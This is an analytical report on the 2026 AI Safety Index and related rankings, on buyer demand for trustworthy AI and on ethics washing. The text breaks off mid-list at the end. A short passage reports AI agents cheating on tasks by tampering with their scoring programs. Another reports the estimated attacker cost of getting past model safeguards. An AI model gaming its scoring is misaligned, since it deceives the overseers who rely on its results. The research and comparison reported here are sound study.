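The institute published the summer 2026 edition of its index in July, using evidence from before 3 June. It collected facts about nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale where an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4.

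| Company | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Answered the institute's survey | Published its best model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | No | Yes |
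| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | Yes |

The safety ranking roughly follows capability. Anthropic and OpenAI, which led Artificial Analysis's capability index in November, also came first and second on safety. The regional order is the same on both measures. American companies lead on capability, followed by Chinese companies, with Mistral well behind both. On safety, the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, while Mistral scored 0.33.

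The match is looser among mid-ranked companies. xAI trained Grok 4 with far more computation than Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, but scored below both Alibaba and Z.ai on safety. The most capable company isn't always the safest. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked it first on nearly all general capability benchmarks but behind other leading models on safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable and ranked first on safety.

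The leaders scored higher than the other companies, but no company got better than a C+ overall. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, was a D+. One reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing" by marketing their products as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

The index mostly measures what companies do and disclose, not how their models behave. Only 4 of the 37 indicators are collections of safety tests on the models, and the companies rank differently on those. Alibaba had the best result on one, a set of tests that includes resistance to harmful requests, and Z.ai had the best on another. xAI equalled Google on three of the four and beat it on the fourth, although its overall score is a third of Google's. The reviewers marked xAI down because they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety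 team and because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

Mistral came last on all four measures. One of them covers traits such as honesty under pressure and how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Mistral's model was the most poorly calibrated of the eight tested. Poor calibration also matters to buyers, so the low score isn't only about harm to outsiders.

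### Is the index unfair to Mistral?

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says the index penalises open models. It argues that businesses can adapt an open model and add the safety controls they need, and it warns against letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint is partly right, because one indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company that publishes its weights can't fully do. Open models are also easier to manipulate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A reader who worries more about concentrated power than about misuse might accept that risk, but Mistral gets no credit in the index for spreading power more widely.

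But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grades. Z.ai also publishes its best model's weights, and it got a C− for current harms while Mistral got an F. An open developer can still test for dangerous capabilities before release, and has more reason to, because it can't recall the model afterwards. It can also publish a safety framework. Mistral promised to publish one by signing the commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but the institute found none.

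Mistral's argument about customers also covers only harm that a model's user wants to prevent. A careful bank can add its own controls to an open model, but a fraudster who downloads the same model won't.

Not answering the survey may also have lowered Mistral's score. The five companies that answered ranked above the four that didn't. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence about practices that companies hadn't made public. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Still, Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't. A company with good practices would also have had a strong reason to answer the survey's 35 questions, so not answering is weak evidence of poor practices.

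The test averages are also hard to compare. Mistral's model scored 0.14 out of 1 on the social bias test in Stanford University's HELM Safety collection, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 0.33. The software marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a score that low may mean that it failed to recognise many of the model's answers. Google's model scored zero on the same test, but the average of 0.87 that the institute reports for Google matches its other four tests alone. Mistral's average of 0.67 includes the bias test. Without it, Mistral would average about 0.8 and overtake Z.ai.

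That correction doesn't change Mistral's low score on AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies. Its model scored 0.40, while every other tested model scored at least 0.77. However, the institute tested Mistral Large 3, which Mistral has since replaced with Large 4.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel of privacy lawyers would probably have chosen different indicators. But existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's cause, had little effect on the order of the trailing companies, because all six below Google got an F in it. Mistral also got an F in four of the other five domains.

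### What other rankings and tests show

A ranking with different priorities gives similar results for the best-known companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the questions had changed.

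Eight companies appear in both the safety and transparency rankings. AIGazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists their transparency scores as 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI, 32 for DeepSeek, 31 for Meta, 26 for Alibaba, 18 for Mistral and 14 for xAI. The rank correlation between these scores and the safety scores is about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. DeepSeek moves up the most, from seventh of the eight on safety to fourth on transparency.

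The transparency scores weaken Mistral's defence that open models allow outside scrutiny. Mistral lost 37 points in a year, more than any other company that Wan and colleagues compared. They didn't count its flagship of the time as open, so its score can't reflect a penalty for openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out that openness doesn't guarantee transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all had open flagships and averaged only 30. Publishing weights lets outsiders test a model, but it doesn't reveal what data the developer used or which dangers the developer looked for.

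Mistral may have lost points in the 2025 edition because it didn't write its own transparency report, but Anthropic didn't write one either and scored higher than any other developer of leading models.

The companies at the top of the transparency ranking are very different from those at the top of the safety index. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, up from 25 in 2023. None of the three competes for the lead in capability, and all sell mainly to businesses. They are the best evidence that trailing firms can outdo leaders on at least one part of trustworthiness. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American developers want to avoid a bad score but have little incentive to get a very good one, which resembles countersignalling.

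High transparency doesn't show that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's, since a company can disclose in detail that it did very little testing. The institute didn't grade IBM, Writer, AI21, Cohere or Aleph Alpha. Mistral is therefore the only company in the safety index that both trails the leaders and sells itself on trust, and one example isn't enough to tell how safe such companies generally are.

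Tests of misuse show large differences even among American developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliably past the safeguards of four models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's held up against every attack, while xAI's and Google's didn't, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI and Anthropic also do best in tests of whether AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The safety-testing company Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from those two companies. One of Google's smaller models cheated in well over half of its runs. Google's results in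 both sets of tests suggest that being near the front doesn't by itself make a developer's models safe.

Tests that only count refusals can mislead, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore also measures whether models answer harmless requests. This is fairer to companies like Mistral and xAI, whose customers may want fewer refusals, as long as their models still refuse harmful requests.

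### Why the leaders usually score higher

Money explains some of the gap. A leader can spread the cost of testing over more customers and can afford specialists in biological weapons and hacking. But some of what the trailing companies lack is cheap. A start-up can write a whistleblowing policy or answer a survey without a large safety team, and Wan and colleagues found that transparency scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into reporting. xAI is the clearest evidence that money doesn't explain the whole gap, since it could afford one of the largest training runs in the industry and still got a failing grade.

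Leaders also get more attention from governments. In June 2026 the American government had Anthropic restrict access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they blame on chatbots.

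Law and politics may matter as much as a company's place in the race. All five American companies in the safety index, including xAI, have published safety frameworks, and none of the other four has. Several American states and the EU now impose safety duties on the largest developers. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated text, so DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do, while Anthropic and OpenAI don't. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by their voluntary promises.

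More capable models also need more safeguards. A developer can justify releasing a weak model by arguing that it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Once that is no longer true, the case for release depends on the model's safeguards, as the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes. The post found Google's account of its safeguards thin and xAI's claims dubious, so a company that needs good safeguards may not have them. Safeguards also don't automatically improve with capability. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that models trained to reason step by step are far more capable than others but about as safe.

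The institute grades every company against the same standard, which complicates the comparison because less capable models may need fewer safeguards. Suppose a leader's model could do 100 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 95 per cent of it. A trailing company's model could do only 10 units, and its safeguards prevent 40 per cent. The public would face almost the same risk from both companies, with 5 units of harm remaining for the leader and 6 for the trailing company, despite their very different safety practices.

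That excuse stops being valid as the trailing company improves. If its next model is as capable as the leader's is today and its safeguards are no better, the remaining harm rises from 6 units to 60. DeepSeek is only months behind, so it could reach that point soon. Mistral has more time, but it can't add safeguards later to models that people have already downloaded.

The gap in safety practices hasn't been closing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition of the index, reported that the top companies were pulling further ahead. Since then, the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, though OpenAI's score has slipped too.

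### How Anthropic went from challenger to leader

Anthropic once looked like a trailing company that competed on trustworthiness. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, partly to give safety more weight, and it released its first chatbot months after ChatGPT. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from a major developer, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them.

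Anthropic's history gives the motive claim only limited support. The company was behind when it adopted the brand, but its founders had worked on AI safety before they had a product to sell. It also kept the brand after taking the lead, when a company that used trust only to make up for weaker models would have had less reason to. Its example shows that a company with a reputation for safety can catch up, but not whether the reputation helped.

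Anthropic has sometimes lost business because of its principles. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its models, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company only pretending to care would have been less likely to give up that money. The institute's reviewers still criticised its other military work, including a reported link to an air strike on an Iranian school. Anthropic also weakened its privacy policy in August 2025. Until then it had generally trained on consumers' conversations only with their permission, and now it does so unless they opt out.

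The most important retreat is from the promise to pause. In early 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar pledges. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

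The companies' main reason is that a pause by one developer might not make anyone safer. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security measures lose much of their value unless the rest of the field adopts them.

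The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning when the lead is small. But it also implies that a leader can be more cautious as its lead grows. A company that profits from continuing also has a financial reason to believe its rivals are close.

The new pledges also give buyers and governments less information about how careful a company is. A careless company would hesitate to promise an unconditional pause, because keeping that promise could seriously hurt its business. It could more easily promise to pause only if competitors also stop, since it would give up almost nothing until they did. In Anthropic's defence, an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one that the company would break under pressure, because it doesn't lead people to rely on a pause that won't happen.

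In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three want other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None has offered to pause first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

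## Do buyers choose or pay more for trustworthy AI?

Anthropic has the best safety grades of the large AI developers and some of the largest sales to businesses. It is hard to tell how much safety contributes to those sales, because Anthropic's models are also among the best at writing software, which is what many of its customers want them for. Most evidence about buyers has this problem. People say they want trustworthy AI, but when they pay for a product that seems trustworthy, they often do so for other reasons.

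### What people say about trusting AI

The largest recent survey is KPMG and the University of Melbourne's, which ranked Canada near the bottom on trust. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and 43 per cent thought current regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. Yet 66 per cent regularly used AI, as Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. So at least a fifth of respondents regularly used AI without being willing to trust it.

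People who distrust AI may have good reasons to use it anyway. Someone can use a chatbot to draft an invitation without trusting it with a medical decision, and many people use AI for free or because their employer expects it. General distrust is therefore a poor predictor of what people will buy.

Trust may matter more for whether people pay than for how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents that handle tasks in different parts of life. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee (an odds ratio of 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust didn't significantly predict the amount. If the same is true of trust in a particular seller, a good reputation would bring in more customers without letting the seller charge each of them more. But the study asked about trust in AI generally, so it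 doesn't show that customers would choose the more trusted of two companies.

People also differ in which ethical qualities they want. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each system had four of eleven ethical principles, described in phrases such as "designed to be fair in operation". Privacy was the most popular principle, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm mattered more to people choosing a medical system than to those choosing one that assesses bank loans.

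These preferences were weak. By the formula that Carroll and colleagues used, about 56 per cent of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity, the least popular principle. The largest group, 47 per cent of participants, cared about only one principle, responsibility. The systems had no prices and didn't differ in capability, so nobody had to give up anything to get an ethical one.

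### What people would pay in experiments

Survey choices are more realistic when the options have prices. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user saw six pairs of imaginary subscriptions and chose one or neither from each pair. The subscriptions differed in price, whether employees might read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained advertising. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, then calculated the monthly discount that would make up for each unwelcome feature.

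| What the user avoids | Average value per month | Value for non-sensitive tasks | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Advertising in answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These are large sums compared with a typical subscription of about $20, but they probably overstate what a company could charge. The calculation leaves out choices in which people rejected both subscriptions, and nobody had to pay for the subscription they chose. More than 80 per cent of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

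Ignorance may explain part of this difference, because people can't reward a company for a policy they don't know about. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, even after Zou accounted for how concerned they were. But knowledgeable users may differ in other ways, so telling everyone about the policies might have a smaller effect.

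In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 participants a choice with small amounts of real money at stake. Participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins, or give an AI system some personal data and get a basket worth 35 coins, where 50 coins were worth $1. In some versions, the data might leak to a seller's pricing software, which would then charge the participant 30 coins more. In a neutral version, a lottery decided whether participants paid the same surcharge, and no data leaked.

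When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half used the AI, as in the neutral version. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, 56 per cent used it in the neutral version, but only 34 per cent did when a leak would reveal their age, gender and income. Vague privacy risks put people off more than equally vague financial risks. A seller might therefore win customers by giving a credible figure for the risk, even without reducing it.

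Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. Bidding more than 15 coins made no financial sense, because anyone could avoid the risk without the label by taking the standard basket and giving up 15 coins of value. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues concluded that demand for privacy labels is strong.

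There are two reasons to doubt this. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so people who bid at random would also have averaged 15. And participants bid about as much in the neutral version, where they were only paying to avoid a lottery. Their later bids are better evidence that they cared about privacy. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins (6 cents), while those who had lost the lottery didn't. That suggests demand for privacy increases after a visible failure, though the increase here was small.

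König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, had people choose between personal AI assistants with different features. People valued explanations of how an assistant worked, but a small extra cost cancelled out that value, and they hardly cared about energy efficiency. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to produce such assistants and that governments would have to regulate.

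None of these experiments with prices offered protection against misuse or catastrophe. They measured what buyers would pay to protect themselves, which is weak evidence of what they would pay to protect strangers.

### When shoppers spent money on privacy

The best-known evidence from actual purchases predates modern AI. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007, journal version 2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues had people in Pittsburgh buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each about $15, from real online shops. Participants used their own credit cards, received $45 and kept whatever they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive shop cost them money.

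The search results listed the cheapest shop first. One group saw only these results. Another also saw up to four green boxes beside some shops, rating their privacy policies. A third group saw the same boxes but was told that they rated accessibility for people with poor eyesight, to test whether any reassuring symbol would attract buyers.

Participants who saw the privacy ratings paid about 4 per cent more than those who saw no ratings, or 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the sex toy. Among battery buyers, 47.4 per cent of those who saw the privacy ratings bought from the shop with the best one, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who saw no ratings, according to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The accessibility ratings made no significant difference to what people paid.

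The experiment is good evidence that some people will pay for privacy if they can easily compare it while shopping. It can't show how much the general public would pay. Tsai and colleagues had only 48 complete responses and had screened out the one-eighth of applicants who were least worried about privacy. The shops with the best ratings charged at most about 10 per cent more than the cheapest, so nobody could pay a large premium.

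The ratings were also based on the shops' own privacy policies, not on an inspection of what they did with the data, so buyers were paying for a claim about privacy. A dishonest shop with a well-written policy could have earned four green boxes and the extra 60 cents.

Germans who pay for AI cite data protection less often than performance or reliability. In early 2026, 13 per cent of German AI users paid for at least one AI product, spending an average of €20 a month, according to *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. Of those who paid, 67 per cent cited access to more capable models as a reason, 55 per cent better results, 51 per cent technical stability and 38 per cent better data protection. About 5 per cent of all AI users surveyed were therefore paying partly for data protection. These percentages are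 rough because the survey had only about 75 paying users.

Bitkom's president still saw an opportunity for European companies to compete on data protection and trust. Germans do worry about foreign control. In another Bitkom survey, *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026), 72 per cent saw a dependence on the United States in AI. But a person can regret that dependence and still pay for ChatGPT because it works better.

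### Why companies choose a supplier

Businesses have more reason than consumers to investigate a supplier, and they spend more. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 46 per cent of organisations cited "security and safety considerations" as a reason for switching to a new language model. Price came next with 44 per cent, then performance with 42 per cent.

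But that answer didn't separate protecting a company's own data from preventing misuse. The same survey reported that some companies switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the best model available. If safety had been their main reason, they could have switched earlier, since Anthropic had marketed itself on safety from the start.

Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed about 150 technical leaders and found that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 32 per cent of business usage, ahead of OpenAI with 25 per cent, Google with 20 per cent and DeepSeek with 1 per cent (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025). It also found that spending was concentrated on a few high-performing models, and it called writing code AI's first breakout use. BigDATAwire summarised the result as "performance dictates vendor choice". Menlo Ventures has invested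 heavily in Anthropic, so it had an interest in reporting Anthropic's success, but it had less reason to credit that success to coding rather than to safety.

Another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first instead, with about 56 per cent of business spending on models, though 44 per cent of the companies were using Anthropic's models in their operations. It covered 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Menlo Ventures measured usage and included start-ups, which may explain part of the difference. Both surveys are also about a year old or more, which is a long time in this market.

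Consumers' habits support the view that people choose Claude for coding. In Zou's survey, among people who ranked both companies on trust, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 per cent put it above Google's Gemini. Yet only 7 per cent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT, though Claude's share for coding was 33 per cent. If people chose Claude mainly because they trusted it, its share should be highest for sensitive uses such as companionship or personal advice, but they used it significantly more for coding than for companionship.

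Using a product may also lead people to trust it. In the survey, 76 per cent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou notes that the survey can't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If trust comes from use, a trailing company can't rely on its trustworthiness to win its first customers and needs to give them another reason to try the product.

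The companies' revenue shows how much more capability earns. In February 2026 Anthropic reported annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $14 billion. More than $2.5 billion of that came from its own coding tool, Claude Code, and other companies also pay to use its models in their coding tools. Mistral's annualised revenue was about $400 million at around the same time and Cohere's was about $240 million at the end of 2025, so Anthropic was earning over 20 times as much as the two together.

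Mistral and Cohere still had customers, in large part because they offered control over where their models ran. In 2025 Cohere said that about 85 per cent of its business came from private installations. That December, the British bank HSBC agreed to run Mistral's models on its own systems. A bank has commercial reasons to want this, since it must protect its clients' data and keep operating if a supplier withdraws. These sales support the idea that a trailing company can compete on privacy and sovereign control, but they are not evidence that customers pay for safety testing, especially as Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index.

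### When the customer is a government

A government that promotes trustworthy or sovereign AI can also buy it, creating the demand that its strategy assumes. Canada plans to act as an "anchor customer" for its AI companies. In its *Abschlussbericht* (final report), Germany's Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz made a similar proposal its first recommendation, which would commit the state to that role. Such purchases can keep a domestic company in business, but they aren't independent evidence that other buyers want what it sells.

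In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, because it wanted the most advanced American models for national security. xAI, which doesn't sell itself on safety, got the same maximum as Anthropic, so the department paid no visible premium for Anthropic's reputation. It later dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on military use.

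France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral at the end of 2025. It lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure in France, so that the ministry keeps control of its data and technology. The desire for sovereign control can explain the sale, since an army can't depend on a model that a foreign government might switch off. But few private customers have that problem, so the contract is weak evidence of how many of them would make the same choice.

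A government could use its purchases to reward safety more directly, but the effect would depend on the rules of the tender. Suppose safety counts for 10 points out of 100. A supplier that scores 9 against a rival's 4 leads by 5 points, which the rival can make up with a slightly lower price or a more capable model. If the government sets a minimum safety standard, it can exclude careless suppliers, but the remaining suppliers gain nothing by exceeding the standard. A minimum suits dangers that the government can define in advance, while points give suppliers a reason to keep improving.

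### Do buyers punish false claims?

Even an unverified promise carries some risk for a company if customers abandon companies that lie. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested how 401 Americans reacted to false claims about using AI. Participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then imagined falling ill and receiving less money than they expected, and learned whether the company had used AI to calculate the payment. They rated the company and their likelihood of renewing the policy from 1 to 7.

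| What the insurer claimed | What it did | Average attitude towards it | Average likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used AI | It used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| It used AI | It didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| It didn't use AI | It didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| It didn't use AI | It used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each lying company with an honest one that had made the same claim. Falsely claiming to use AI had no significant effect, while falsely denying it had a large one. Participants also felt more betrayed by the false denial.

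A company deciding whether to lie already knows whether it uses AI, so the relevant comparison is between lying and telling the truth about that. An insurer that doesn't use AI scored 3.06 on renewal if it admitted this and 2.22 if it claimed to use AI, a loss of 0.84. An insurer that does use AI lost only 0.09 by denying it.

But participants may have been reacting to AI more than to dishonesty. The only insurer that did noticeably better than the others was the one that neither claimed to use AI nor used it. People who had just received a disappointing insurance payment may have disliked any mention of AI, true or false. The experiment can't separate this dislike from a punishment for lying.

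Its results are therefore a weak guide to how people would react to false ethical claims. Using AI isn't a virtue in the way that fairness is, so a false claim of fairness might cause more anger than a false claim of using AI. Some ethical promises, such as "nobody reads your conversations", are closer to the denial in the experiment because they deny a practice that customers dislike. If such a promise were false, customers might react as badly as participants did to the insurer's hidden use of AI, but the experiment didn't test a claim of that kind.

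The participants also learned the truth with certainty on the next screen, whereas real customers may never find out that a developer skipped its safety tests. And the participants only said what they intended to do. Real customers with the same intentions might still stay because switching is inconvenient or because every rival seems just as bad.

### Which components have paying buyers?

The evidence is much stronger for the parts of trustworthiness that protect the buyer.

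| Component | Best evidence that buyers pay for it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Businesses choose high-performing models, and German users pay for better results and stability | Strong, but hard to separate from capability |
| Sovereign control | Mistral's and Cohere's sales of models that customers run themselves | Strong for some governments and businesses |
| Privacy | Small premiums in real purchases, and 38 per cent of paying German users | Moderate, especially when buyers can easily compare sellers |
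| Fairness | Preferences in a choice experiment without prices | Weak |
| Prevention of misuse | Survey answers that combine safety with data security | Very weak |
| Prevention of catastrophe | None in these surveys, experiments or sales | None |

Buyers might still pay for the last two, despite the lack of evidence. They rarely get to choose between two equally capable models that differ only in how well their developers prevent misuse. An experiment could offer businesses that choice, with a credible safety rating and a real difference in price. Until someone runs one, a company that expects customers to pay for preventing a catastrophe is assuming demand that nobody has observed.

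## Does selling trust raise or lower real investment in safety?

Once a company or government has publicly promised trustworthy AI, its employees, rivals, critics and lawmakers can cite that promise when pressing it to spend more on safety. Trust branding could therefore raise safety investment even if no customer pays extra, but it could also lower investment by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded more. AI companies rarely publish their safety budgets, so the best measurements of these effects come from older industries.

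### How a promise can raise spending

A promise is easiest to check when it includes a specific amount. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led that work, resigned and wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. The figure helped outsiders see that something had gone wrong, but it didn't enable them to force OpenAI to keep its promise.

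Leike's resignation also shows how recruitment can put pressure on a company. A promise of safety attracts employees who care about it, and they can see whether the company keeps its word. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability, found that ambitious promises raised employees' moral expectations, which could lead them to see the company as hypocritical when it fell short. A company that wants to keep such employees may have to spend more on safety than its customers would demand.

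Hiring safety researchers adds less to the world's safety research if they would have done similar work elsewhere. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who served on the EU's expert group on AI, complained in a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche*, that companies were hiring computer scientists before they had finished their doctorates. He estimated that universities would have to pay at least four times a professor's salary to get them back.

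Rivals may also copy a safety promise. Other developers followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But copying a document costs much less than copying a testing programme. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) drew on interviews with people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms differed considerably in how they used ethics. Companies with similar frameworks could therefore be spending very different amounts on safety.

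Selling trust may affect safety investment most through legislation, because a law also applies to companies that never made safety promises. Companies that already pay for safety testing may support a law requiring it, since their rivals would then have to pay for it too.

Something like this may have happened in the American chemical industry. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how the industry's main trade association drew up its own accident-prevention programme around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act. The programme had much in common with the rules Congress eventually passed, which required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. The association may have shown lawmakers that such rules were practical, or it may have hoped to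 avoid stricter ones. In AI, Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements.

### How a promise can replace safety work

Trust branding can raise a company's safety budget while reducing its most useful safety work. Suppose a company's safety staff spend 60 hours a week on research and 40 on record-keeping. The company then applies for a trust label that requires 70 hours of record-keeping a week, and hires enough people to bring the total to 110 hours. The safety budget rises by 10 per cent, but research falls by a third, from 60 hours to 40.

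The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, employees neglect the others. An AI certifier can easily check whether a company has a risk officer, a written policy and complete training records, but not whether its researchers are looking for the right dangers. Records have some value, since writing down a test can reveal that nobody ran it properly. But if a label rewards only records, companies will mostly respond by producing more of them.

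Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied restaurant hygiene grades, had a similar worry about grading health insurers. He warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal.

A trailing company might also drop its safety promises once it has a real chance of catching up. Suppose its reputation for caution is worth €200 million, and overtaking the leader would be worth €10 billion. While the company is far behind, skipping its safety tests might raise its chance of overtaking by only half a percentage point. That is worth €50 million, less than its reputation, so it keeps testing. When it has almost caught up, skipping the tests might raise the chance by 5 percentage points. That is worth €500 million, so the company gains by skipping them even if it loses its reputation.

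This is a prediction, and the best-known retreats don't fit it well, because neither involved a trailing actor about to catch up. The EU loosened its rules as it fell further behind, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause after it had reached the front. Both retreats do suggest that competitive pressure makes promises hard to keep.

### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical claims or procedures in place of real changes in conduct. Critics worry that it misleads customers and could also persuade governments not to regulate, which would lower safety investment across a whole industry.

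*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". Wagner described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been transferred without a legal basis, and blamed the British government.

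Wagner also criticised the European Commission, which planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't simply enforce those rights in digital technology. People can go to court when someone violates their rights, but not when someone breaks a guideline. The Commission had also threatened stricter regulation without explaining what would trigger it. Wagner thought companies would probably have to break the guidelines often and very publicly before officials made them binding.

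He didn't reject ethics altogether. He set six conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- The organisation involves the people affected early and regularly.
- Independent outsiders can oversee it.
- It explains how it makes decisions.
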